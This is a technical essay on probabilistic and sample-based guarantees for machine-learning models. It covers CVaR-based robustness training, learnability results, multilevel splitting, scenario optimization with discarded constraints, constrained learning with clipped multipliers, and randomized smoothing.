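More demanding guarantees are less resistant to outliers. At 99% coverage with 99 points, the threshold is the largest score, so a single outlier determines it. At 90% coverage, the threshold for the ten island parcels is also their largest score, so one misrecorded delivery can make every island interval useless.

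## What is gained by asking for most points in a neighbourhood instead of all?

A model that has fitted some wrong labels can have an error close to every input and still be right at 99% of the points in each neighbourhood. Robey and colleagues trained models for correctness at most points, called probabilistic robustness. This does not protect against someone who searches for the remaining 1%, but it can reduce accuracy very little. It is less certain to reduce the amount of training data needed.

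### The level that few perturbations exceed

For an input $x$ with label $y$, let $s(x)$ be the share of perturbations $v$ that the model misclassifies, under a chosen distribution over the set $V$. The worst-case loss is 1 if any perturbation leads to a wrong class. The probabilistic loss is 1 only if $s(x)>\rho$, so the training goal is to minimise

$$P_{x,y}\big(s(x)>\rho\big).$$

For a general loss, Robey and colleagues replace the largest loss in the neighbourhood with $u_\rho(x)$, the smallest value that at most a fraction $\rho$ of the losses there exceed. Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally likely perturbations have a loss of 0.2 and the other ten have a loss of 5. The largest loss is 5, the mean is about 0.25, and $u_{0.01}$ is 0.2. Constraints that need to hold only with a set probability are called chance constraints, and operations researchers have used them since the 1950s.

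At $\rho=0$, this quantile is the essential supremum, which is the largest loss apart from exceptions of probability zero. At $\rho=1/2$, it is the median. A symmetric perturbation distribution doesn't guarantee that the median equals the average loss, although Robey and colleagues state that it does, and the two differ in the example. For a linear classifier and a symmetric distribution, $\rho=1/2$ gives the ordinary classification error, because more than half of the perturbed points fall on the wrong side of the boundary exactly when $x$ does.

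### Training on the worst share

A quantile is hard to minimise, partly because it can jump when the model changes slightly. Robey and colleagues therefore train on $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$, the mean of the worst share $\rho$ of losses, which is the tightest convex upper bound on $u_\rho$. It has a convenient formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\min_\alpha\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,E_v\big[\max(\text{loss}-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

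The best $\alpha$ is the quantile, which is 0.2 in the example with $\rho=0.02$. The formula then gives $0.2+0.01\times4.8/0.02=2.6$, which is the mean of ten losses of 5 and ten of 0.2.

For each training input, the algorithm draws 20 random perturbations and compares their losses with $\alpha$. If more than a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed $\alpha$, it raises $\alpha$; otherwise it lowers $\alpha$. After about ten such steps, it adjusts the network to reduce the losses above $\alpha$. Finding $\alpha$ is a convex problem for any network, whereas finding the worst perturbation generally is not.

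*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos et al., 2023) shows that for classification errors $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$ equals $\min(s/\rho,1)$, where $s$ is the fraction of perturbations the model misclassifies. If $s$ is 2% and $\rho$ is 5%, the threshold loss is 0 and CVaR is 0.4. CVaR is never below the threshold loss, so if CVaR averages 0.1 over inputs, at most 10% of inputs violate the requirement.

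But training with a given $\rho$ does not guarantee that tolerance. With 20 perturbations and $\rho=0.01$, the worst 1% is a fifth of one perturbation, so the algorithm in effect uses the largest of the 20 losses. On average, about 5% of all possible perturbations have a higher loss than that. Robey and colleagues also tried values of $\rho$ up to 4 and found that larger ones tended to give better results, perhaps because training is unstable at small values. For $\rho$ above 1, the formula has no minimum and no longer defines a CVaR. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Bungert and colleagues, training with $\rho=0.5$ gave better results at a 1% tolerance than training with $\rho=0.01$.

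### Powers and exponentials of the loss

Two earlier proposals also lie between the average and the worst case. One uses the $L^q$ norm of the loss over the neighbourhood, and the other an exponential average:

$$\big(E_v[\text{loss}^q]\big)^{1/q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1t\log E_v\big[e^{t\cdot\text{loss}}\big].$$

Both equal the average loss when $q=1$ or $t$ is close to 0, and approach the essential supremum as $q$ or $t$ grows. The table compares them for classification errors at a single input.

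| Perturbations misclassified | Threshold, $\rho=5\%$ | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ | $L^q$ norm, $q=10$ | Exponential, $t=10$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1 |

Robey and colleagues object that the $L^q$ norm is hard to compute during training, that the gradient of the exponential average becomes unstable for large $t$, and that neither $q$ nor $t$ has a clear relationship to robustness. The last objection is too strong for a single input, where the norm is $s^{1/q}$ and so determines $s$, the fraction of perturbations that the model misclassifies. But it does apply to averages over many inputs. An average norm of 0.5 with $q=10$ could mean that the model misclassifies 0.1% of perturbations at every input, or all perturbations at half of the inputs.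 The average $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ would be 0.02 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

### Why the accuracy cost can vanish

Robey and colleagues show how little the relaxation can reduce accuracy in a two-class problem. The inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Perturbations are uniform over a ball of radius $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$.

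If the classes are equally common, the best classifier checks which side of the midpoint an input lies on along the direction of $\mu$. Suppose an input lies on the correct side at distance $m$ from the boundary. A perturbation changes its class only by moving it more than $m$ towards the boundary, and such perturbations form a cap of the ball. Let $v_\rho$ be the distance from the centre of the ball at which a cap contains a share $\rho$ of the volume. The input fails if $m$ is less than $v_\rho$, so the failure rate is

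$$\Phi\big(v_\rho-\lVert\mu\rVert\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The table uses $\lVert\mu\rVert=2$ and $\epsilon=1$.

| Requirement | Dimensions | Distance $v_\rho$ | Inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Any | 0 | 2.3% |
| 99% of perturbations | 3,072 | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| 99% of perturbations | 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| 99% of perturbations | 10 | 0.63 | 8.6% |
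| 99% of perturbations | 2 | 0.93 | 14.3% |
| All perturbations | Any | 1 | 15.9% |

In high dimensions $v_\rho$ is about $\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)/\sqrt d$, so the extra failures vanish as $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed positive $\rho$. At $\rho=0$, $v_\rho$ equals $\epsilon$ in every dimension, so the extra failures remain.

In high dimensions, almost all random perturbations have nearly the full length $\epsilon$, since a ball with 95% of the radius contains only 0.6% of the volume in 100 dimensions. But that length is spread over all $d$ coordinates, so a perturbation typically moves the input only about $\epsilon/\sqrt d$ in any given direction. The worst perturbation points straight at the boundary in any number of dimensions, but in high dimensions almost none of the ball's volume lies near it. The share of the volume more than half a radius from the centre in the direction of the boundary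 is 20% in two dimensions and about 4 in 100 million in 100 dimensions.

When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is best by every criterion in the table, and only its score changes. When one class is rare, the criterion also affects which classifier is best. If 10% of inputs belong to the class centred at $\mu$, the most accurate classifier misses 7% of that class's inputs. If the classifier must be correct for all perturbations, the best one misses 18%, because its boundary moves towards the rare class. If it must be correct for only 99% of perturbations in 3,072 dimensions, the boundary hardly moves, and the best classifier misses 7.5%.

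The same effect occurs in linear regression. Suppose the slopes of the true linear function form a vector of length 1, each input coordinate and the label noise have standard deviation 1, and perturbations have length at most 1. The linear model with the smallest average worst-case squared loss always predicts zero and has a loss of 2. If we discard the worst 1% of perturbations in 3,072 dimensions, the true function has a loss of about 1.07, compared with 1 without perturbations.

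So in high dimensions the relaxed requirement has little downside, partly because it is only slightly stricter than requiring ordinary accuracy. An adversary can still find the worst perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the network that Robey and colleagues trained correctly classified at least 99% of sampled perturbations for 89% of test images, but under a PGD attack it correctly classified fewer than 1% of images.

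### Does it take fewer examples to learn?

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that assign class 1 above some temperature have VC dimension 1, because they can give one temperature either label but can never label the lower of two temperatures 1 and the higher one 0. In ordinary learning, any class with finite VC dimension can be learned, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension. In robust learning, the number depends on how many inputs can pass or fail in every possible combination.

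Robey and colleagues construct a class of classifiers for which the relaxation reduces the number of training examples needed. For a tolerance of 1%, the construction uses eight inputs with label 1, whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, and 256 classifiers, each with its own eight-digit binary code. Every classifier outputs 1 except on small patches. For instance, if the third digit of its code is 1, it outputs 0 on a patch in the third neighbourhood. Different classifiers use different patches, and each classifier's patches add up to at most 1% of a neighbourhood.

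If all perturbations count, a single patch is a failure, so the 256 codes produce every combination of passes and failures on the eight inputs, and the number of examples needed is proportional to eight. With a 1% tolerance, no patch is large enough to count as a failure. Every classifier then has the same loss on every example, so the learner can pick any of them without looking at data.

So the class is easy to learn because there is nothing left to learn. Robey and colleagues describe the reduction as exponential, but the ratio grows only with the logarithm of $1/\rho$ and is about 21 at a tolerance of one in a million.

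Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that for other classes the relaxation does not help. For every $\rho$ below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, however many examples it is given. A proper learner must output a classifier from the class.

The construction adds a block that takes up exactly a share $\rho$ of each neighbourhood, and every classifier outputs 0 on this block. The block uses up the whole tolerance, so even a tiny extra patch makes the input fail, and all combinations of passes and failures are possible again. The VC dimension stays at most 1 because classifiers with different codes use different patches, so no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

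An example with 3,000 such inputs shows why learning fails. The class contains only the classifiers that fail at exactly 1,000 of them. The data come from 2,000 of the inputs, chosen so that one classifier passes at all of them. After 1,000 examples, a learner can pick a classifier that passes at every input the learner has seen. That classifier must fail at 1,000 of the unseen inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of those inputs can appear in the data. Averaged over the possible choices of the 2,000 inputs, the classifier fails on at least a quarter of the data. Raman and colleagues combine constructions of every size into one class, so no number of examples is enough.

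The two results are compatible because each concerns a single class built specially for the chosen $\rho$. In the first class, the patches are too small to push the errors over the tolerance, while in the second they push the errors just over it. A slightly higher tolerance would remove the difficulty. With ten inputs and $\rho=5\%$, the extra patches take up less than 0.1% of a neighbourhood, so every classifier passes at a tolerance of 5.1%. Even at 5%, a learner that may go outside the class can output 1 everywhere and have no failures. Neither class resembles a neural network, so the results do not show whether the relaxation reduces the data needed in practice.

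### Smoother requirements that restore learnability

The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold at $\rho$. Raman and colleagues prove that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable by minimising the average training loss if the loss changes gradually with the share $s$ of misclassified perturbations. One of their examples is $\min(s/\rho,1)$, which is CVaR for classification errors, so the substitute that makes training practical also removes the learnability problem. Ignoring logarithms, the number of examples in their bound grows as $1/\rho^2$, so reducing $\rho$ from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about 100.

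Another option is to keep the threshold but compare the learner with the best classifier at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*$. For instance, the learner's failure rate at a 5% tolerance should come close to the best possible failure rate at 4%. A loss that rises gradually from 0 at $\rho^*$ to 1 at $\rho$ lies between the two threshold losses, which is enough to prove the guarantee. The number of examples needed grows as $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$.

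The problem also becomes learnable again if there are only $K$ possible perturbations, and a number of examples proportional to $\log K$ is then enough. Digital images always meet this condition. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, there are at most $17^{3072}$ perturbations, and $\log K$ is about 8,700. This factor makes the bound far too large for practical use.

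### Errors at the input itself

The threshold loss has a strange feature. A model can misclassify $x$ itself and have no loss there, as long as it is right on most perturbed versions of $x$. Bungert and colleagues correct this by taking the larger of the ordinary loss at $x$ and the probabilistic loss around it. The average of the corrected loss splits into two parts:

$$P\big(x\text{ misclassified}\big)+P\big(x\text{ correct, but }s(x)>\rho\big).$$

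The second part counts correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the decision boundary. As the neighbourhoods shrink, the ratio of this part to their radius approaches the boundary's weighted length (or area, in three dimensions). Adversarial risk splits in the same way, so both kinds of training penalise long, jagged boundaries.

The correction also matters at large tolerances. Bungert and colleagues show that no value of $\rho$ turns the original CVaR objective into ordinary classification error, because at $\rho=1$ it is the average error over perturbed inputs. Under mild conditions, as $\rho$ goes to zero, the lowest achievable value of either CVaR objective approaches the lowest achievable adversarial risk. The best classifiers can still differ, because an error at a single point has probability zero under uniform perturbations, even if real data often fall exactly there. Adding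 nearby real data to the perturbation distribution removes this difference.

In practice the correction seems to make little difference. Bungert and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 images that a trained network misclassified and perturbed each one 100 times. The network still misclassified most of them every time, but it classified a few correctly under most perturbations. Training with the corrected loss did not clearly reduce the number of such images, probably because the algorithm estimates CVaR from so few perturbations.

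### Which perturbations are likely?

A guarantee for most perturbations depends on how likely each one is. Suppose a classifier uses only the average brightness of an image with 3,072 values, and each value can change by up to $a$. If the changes are independent and uniformly distributed, they largely cancel, and the average rises by more than $0.024a$ only 1% of the time. If a change in lighting shifts all values by the same uniformly distributed amount, the average rises by more than $0.98a$ 1% of the time. This threshold is about 40 times as large, although the set of allowed perturbations and the 1% tolerance are the same.

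Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that people rarely know the true distribution, and that uniform and Gaussian noise are just common illustrations. They propose using the smallest share of correct answers over a whole set $\mathcal P$ of distributions:

$$\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal P}P_{v\sim\omega}\big(h(x+v)=y\big).$$

The average of this score over inputs is at least the worst-case accuracy and at most the accuracy under any single distribution in $\mathcal P$. If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution, the average equals the worst-case accuracy, because one of the distributions puts all its weight on the worst perturbation. The analyst therefore still has to choose which distributions to include in $\mathcal P$.

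One natural set contains the distributions that give no perturbation more than $1/\rho$ times its weight under uniform noise. By the reweighting description of CVaR, the error rate under any of these distributions is at most $\min(s/\rho,1)$. For example, if a model misclassifies 0.1% of uniform perturbations and $\rho = 0.01$, its error rate is at most 10% under every distribution in the set. The lighting change is not in this set, because its perturbations all lie on one line, which has probability zero under independent noise.

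Wang and colleagues search for a harmful distribution of perturbations by training a mixture of Gaussians against a fixed classifier. They tested a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly without perturbation. Each pixel value could change by up to 16/255. The classifier was right 97% of the time under uniform noise, 95% under Gaussian noise and 76% under the learned distribution. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced its accuracy to zero.

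They call the estimate conservative, and it is when compared with uniform noise. But it is not a lower bound, because a search that misses the most harmful distribution gives too high a score. This happened in one of their comparisons, where the estimate was 84% for distributions that could depend on the image and 73% for those that could not. The first group includes the second, so its true lowest score cannot be higher. The 84% estimate must therefore be at least 11 points too high, apart from sampling error.

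### A wrong label in the neighbourhood

Suppose a model has fitted a wrong label close to a test input whose true class is the same throughout its neighbourhood. The input fails if the model must be correct at every point in the neighbourhood, but passes the relaxed criterion if errors fill no more than a share $\rho$ of it. How much they fill depends on how the model fits noise. With 10% label noise, a plain nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about 10% of a densely sampled neighbourhood, and more data does not reduce this share. Nearly every input then fails at $\rho=5\%$ and passes at $\rho=20\%$.

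The weighted nearest-neighbour rule that Belkin and colleagues studied does much better, because the share of space where wrong labels determine its predictions shrinks to zero. If inputs are spread evenly and we ignore the edges of the region, the average share of misclassified perturbations equals the model's overall error rate. By Markov's inequality, a model that is wrong on 0.05% of inputs can then fail at $\rho=1\%$ for at most 5% of inputs. For models of this kind, the relaxation avoids the result that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable when there is enough noisy data.

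In training, the effect of a wrong label depends on how dense the data are. The tolerance applies to perturbations, so it does not let the model ignore a share of the examples, as trimmed fitting does. At $\rho=1\%$, a model has no loss on a wrongly labelled example only if it outputs the wrong label on at least 99% of the neighbourhood. A narrow spike at the example, the kind of fit that makes overfitting benign, does not reduce the threshold loss. If 20 training inputs share nearly the same neighbourhood and one has a wrong label, the model gets the lowest loss by following the majority. But if the wrongly labelled input is alone in its neighbourhood, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting the wrong label on almost all of it.

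The relaxation also lets training inputs with different labels lie much closer together. With perturbations uniform over balls of radius $\epsilon$, two such inputs must be at least $2\epsilon$ apart if the model must classify every perturbation correctly. If it may misclassify a share $\rho$ of each ball, they need to be only $2v_\rho$ apart, which is $0.084\epsilon$ for $\rho=1\%$ in 3,072 dimensions. A boundary halfway between them then satisfies both requirements. If one label is wrong, the model has no training loss on either example, but it is wrong on 99% of the ball around the mislabelled one.

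## How can a sample show that a requirement holds for most inputs?

Nobody can check a model on every input or perturbation, so a claim that it meets a requirement on 99% of them has to be based on a sample. If someone chooses the model before drawing the sample, counting failures is enough. If the same sample also helps to choose the model, the calculation has to account for that choice.

### Counting the failures of a fixed model

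The zero-failure bound has a version for tests that turn up some failures. Suppose a fixed model fails on $k$ of $n$ independent test inputs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which this sum equals $\delta$. If the failure rate were higher than the bound, the probability of observing so few failures would be below $\delta$, which is why the bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$. The table shows the bound for 1,000 tests and 95% confidence.

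| Failures in 1,000 tests | True failure rate may still be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.77% |
| 10 | 1.7% |

Checking for very rare failures takes far more tests. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Estimating a rate of about one in a billion to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, and therefore about 100 billion tests.

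Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce this number with multilevel splitting, a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for simulating particles. It needs a score for how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that zero or more means failure. The method then works in rounds:

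1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and find the level that the top 10% of their scores reach.
2. Keep those 1,000 inputs and copy them at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Find the new top 10% and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives an estimate of the failure rate. A rate of one in a billion takes nine rounds that each keep 10%. These rounds need about 90 million evaluations of the network in total, and under ideal conditions the error is about 9%, similar to the error from 100 billion plain tests.

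Webb and colleagues tried multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 stated properties. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed violations of eight. A typical run of multilevel splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The method also ran on an image network with about 2 million parameters.

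Unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, the result is an estimate without a proved confidence level. The random steps have to explore the inputs above each level well, and they can miss a small region of failures if the scores do not rise near it. Any failure the method finds proves that the requirement does not always hold. Webb and colleagues also caution that the method is less suitable when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the closest failure may then matter more than how common failures are.

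### Fitting a model to sampled constraints

Now suppose we want to choose parameters $\theta$ at the lowest cost $c(\theta)$, subject to a requirement $g(\theta,z)\le0$ on most examples $z$. As a chance constraint, this is

$$\min_\theta\ c(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_z\big(g(\theta,z)\le0\big)\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

This problem is usually hard to solve, even when the probability distribution is known. The scenario approach, which *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) helped to introduce, replaces it with an easier one. The analyst draws $N$ examples and enforces the requirement on each one.

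Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, illustrate this with 1,650 random points in the plane. They look for the straight strip of smallest vertical width that contains all the points. This is minimax fitting, since half the strip's width is the largest residual from its center line. With 99.999% confidence, at least 99% of new points from the same distribution will fall inside the strip, whatever that distribution is.

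The guarantee requires a convex problem. For each example, any weighted average of two acceptable parameter settings must also be acceptable, and the cost must be convex too. Fitting a polynomial or a spline within a given tolerance meets this condition, but training a neural network generally does not. For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables, let $V$ be the share of all examples on which the solution breaks the requirement. Then

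$$P_S[\,V>\varepsilon\,]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the Clopper–Pearson sum with $k=d-1$. Choosing $d$ variables so that all $N$ examples comply therefore gives the same guarantee as testing a fixed model on $N$ examples and seeing $d-1$ failures. The strip has three variables (slope, intercept and half-width), so it has the same guarantee as a fixed strip that missed two of 1,650 points.

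The theorem holds because at most $d$ examples determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The strip, for example, touches three points. If the strip determined by a given three points misses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, the other $N-3$ points all fall inside it with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-3}$. Summing over every group of three bounds the probability that the fitted strip misses more than $\varepsilon$ by $\binom{N}{3}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-3}$.

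For the 1,650 points that sum is 48.4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Campi and Garatti instead calculate the exact distribution of $V$ for problems in which exactly $d$ examples always determine the solution. They then show that other convex problems do at least as well.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler condition that is sufficient for $V\le\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$:

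$$N\ \ge\ \frac2\varepsilon\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\beta$ of one in a million and $d=10$, this gives 953 examples. The exact sum gives only 643, and a fixed model with no failures would need 270. Increasing the confidence by reducing $\beta$ to one in a trillion adds only about 550 examples to the 953, whereas halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the 953.

The examples can also be simulated. Campi and colleagues designed a controller with two adjustable settings to suppress noise in a system whose properties were uncertain. They drew 5,206 versions of the system and chose the settings that minimised the largest output variance among them, which was 1.16. With near certainty, the variance is at most 1.16 for at least 99% of possible versions, weighted by the distribution they drew from.

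### Discarding outliers

Suppose ten of the 1,650 points are outliers far above the line. The strip has to contain them, so it is very wide. The guarantee remains valid but is hardly useful. The analyst can discard the ten points and fit a narrower strip to the rest, but the guarantee is then weaker.

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, describe the standard bound for $r$ discarded examples, which Campi and Garatti proved:

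$$P_S[\,V>\varepsilon\,]\ \le\ \binom{r+d-1}{r}\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Each discarded example counts as one more failure in the sum. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the choice of which examples to discard. The bound holds only if the final solution violates every discarded example, as a narrow strip does when it excludes distant outliers. At the same 99.999% confidence, discarding ten points raises the permitted failure rate from 1% to 2.4%.

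The factor grows quickly, reaching about 13 billion for ten variables and 50 discarded examples. Romao and colleagues remove it by discarding examples in batches. In the strip problem, their method fits the strip, discards the three points that determine it, and repeats. They also drop the condition that the final solution must violate every discarded example. They prove that their bound cannot be improved in general.

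However, removing points in batches can discard good points along with the outliers. The strip always touches points on both edges, so if all the outliers lie above the line, each batch contains at most two of them. Removing ten outliers then takes at least five rounds and 15 discarded points, which gives a permitted failure rate of 2.5%. The older bound gives 3.0% for 15 discarded points, but it applies even if only the ten outliers are discarded, which lowers the rate to 2.4%. Keeping the rate at 1% with 15 discarded points would require about 4,200 points in total.

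### When the problem is not convex

In a non-convex problem, there is no general limit on how many examples determine the solution, so it could depend on all of them. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the scenario approach to non-convex problems and to decisions that do not come from minimising an objective function.

One way to get a guarantee is to count, after fitting, how many examples are enough to reproduce the solution. Call this number $k$. Repeating the argument about groups of examples, and dividing $\beta$ equally among the $N$ possible values of $k$ below $N$, gives the limit

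$$\varepsilon(k)=1-\Big(\frac{\beta}{N\binom Nk}\Big)^{\frac1{N-k}}.$$

For $N=1{,}000$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, the permitted failure rate is 7.3% if $k=10$ and 32% if $k=100$. For a convex problem with ten variables, it would be 3.2%. *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) derives confidence intervals for the failure rate that are centred on $k/N$, which is 1% for $k=10$ and 10% for $k=100$. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) covers fits that relax some of the constraints.

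Counting the examples that affect the model is unlikely to give a useful bound for a large neural network. Leaving out almost any training example changes the final weights a little, so $k$ is close to $N$ and the bound on the failure rate is close to 100%. The usual solution is to hold back a test set, so that the finished network can be treated as a fixed model when it is tested. If it fails on three of 1,000 held-back examples, the bound of 0.77% applies, however complicated the training was.

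### Requiring the constraint everywhere

A test set can measure how often a network violates a requirement, but training has to make violations rare. In everywhere learning, Boero and colleagues minimise an average loss while requiring a second loss to stay below a limit with probability one under the data distribution. This is a chance constraint with no violations allowed ($\varepsilon=0$). From a finite sample, they aim only for a model that, for a chosen $\varepsilon>0$, meets the limit on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs and has an average loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under the full constraint.

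In ordinary learning theory, such results follow from uniform convergence, which means that sample averages come close to true averages for all models in the class at once. Boero and colleagues show that this is not enough here, using the problem of minimising $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta\le x$ for almost every $x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The solution is $\theta=0$, where the objective equals 1. With a sample, the solution is the smallest sampled $x$, and the objective is too low because the sample contains no values closer to 0.

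How much too low the cost is depends on how often small values occur. If $x$ is spread evenly, the smallest of 1,000 samples is typically about 0.001 and the cost is off by about 0.002. But if the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{1-1/x}$, small values are extremely rare, and the cost is off by about 0.24 with 1,000 samples and still off by 0.13 with a million. The averages converge at the usual rate in both cases, but no rate for the cost can hold for every distribution.

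The difficulty concerns only the objective value. This is a convex scenario problem with one variable, so with 1,000 samples the chosen $\theta$ violates the constraint for at most 0.3% of inputs at 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. A sample can therefore show that a requirement holds for most inputs, but not what objective value would be needed to meet it for all of them.

### Multipliers and clipping

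Boero and colleagues explain the problem with Lagrange multipliers. Each example $z$ gets a weight $\lambda(z)\ge0$, and training minimises

$$E\big[\text{average-loss term}\big]+E\big[\lambda(z)\,\ell(z)\big],$$

where $\ell(z)$ is positive when the example breaks its constraint. The weight rises as long as the constraint is broken and falls once there is room to spare. At the optimum, $\lambda(z)$ equals the effect of relaxing the constraint at $z$ on the best achievable value, divided by how often $z$ occurs. A large multiplier therefore marks a region that matters a great deal to the solution but rarely appears in a sample.

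In the example, only the constraint at $x=0$ matters. Relaxing it by a small amount lowers the cost by twice that amount, but the probability of drawing exactly 0 is zero, so the multiplier is infinite. If no multiplier exceeds $\gamma$, the best value of this weighted problem calculated from the sample is within

$$2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$$

of the true one with high probability. Here $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the uniform-convergence errors for the two losses. If both are 0.01, the bound is 0.03 for $\gamma=1$ and 0.52 for $\gamma=50$.

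Clipping the multipliers at $\gamma$ during training keeps them from becoming too large. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to letting each example exceed its limit by an amount $u(z)$, with a penalty of $\gamma$ times the average excess. Such a penalty tends to concentrate the excess on a few examples. In one illustration, they fit a polynomial to a noisy sine wave, requiring it to pass within a set distance of every point. Clipping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed this constraint at a small share of the points and gave a smoother curve that predicted better. Clipping also limits the influence of an outlier, whose multiplier could otherwise keep growing.

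But clipping can relax the constraint for many inputs. In the one-variable example with evenly spread $x$, it gives $\theta=2/(2+\gamma)$, which is also the share of inputs that break the constraint. That share is 3.8% at $\gamma=50$ and two thirds at $\gamma=1$. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the sample represent the problem more accurately, but it also makes the problem less demanding.

The theory is weaker for neural networks. The objective has an extra error that depends on how well the networks can approximate averages of one another. When training uses multipliers, Boero and colleagues prove only that at least one network that minimises the weighted loss has the guarantee, and training may find a different one.

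### Experiments with language models

Boero and colleagues tested the method on predicting whether a team of language-model agents would solve a programming task. The predictor received the task and a description of how the agents work together. The constraint limited the loss on each example. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and the much smaller HumanEval.

The constrained predictor had a loss below 1.5 on nearly all test examples, so it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22% on those examples. With multipliers clipped at 1, its loss on HumanEval was 11.2% lower than that of a predictor trained on average loss alone, and its accuracy was 10.0% higher in relative terms. On MBPP, its loss was 41.1% higher, but its accuracy was only 0.7% lower. Most of that extra loss probably came from examples that the predictor still classified correctly, but with less confidence.

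In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tuned small language models in a similar way. In a safety task, the model's probability of refusing had to be at least a set value for every harmful prompt and at most a set value for every harmless one, while the model stayed close to a helpful reference model. The other tasks were deciding when to call a software tool and ranking text passages for a search query. The table gives the mean of the worst 5% of constraint losses on test data ($\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$). The scales differ between tasks.

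| Task | Fixed penalty | Constraint on the average | Constraint on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Calling tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Tightening the average constraint or raising the penalty in the ranking task did not remove the large violations. With constraints on every example, the safety model refused all held-out harmful prompts, and its helpfulness score on harmless instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average constraints or the baseline methods lowered that score by 9%. A model with a perfect score on 300 test prompts, for example, could still have a true failure rate of 1%.

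Hounie and colleagues object to chance constraints because these limit how often violations occur but not how large they are. Their own relaxation penalizes the average squared excess, so large violations add disproportionately to the penalty. Relaxing the constraints this way kept the safety model closer to its reference model. However, the share of its responses that a separate classifier judged harmless fell from 96% to 77% with a mild relaxation and to 60% with a stronger one.

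### A vote that covers every nearby point

Sampling can even yield an all-points guarantee if we change the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier $h$ with a smoothed classifier. Its output at $x$ is the class that $h$ returns most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of $x$. If that class gets a share $p>1/2$ of the votes, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point within Euclidean distance

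$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p$. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$.

The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies of $x$ fall on one side, $x is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.58. Moving $x$ that far straight towards the boundary makes the vote a tie. Cohen and colleagues prove that with any other shape of boundary, the winning class keeps at least as many votes after a move of the same length as it would with a flat one.

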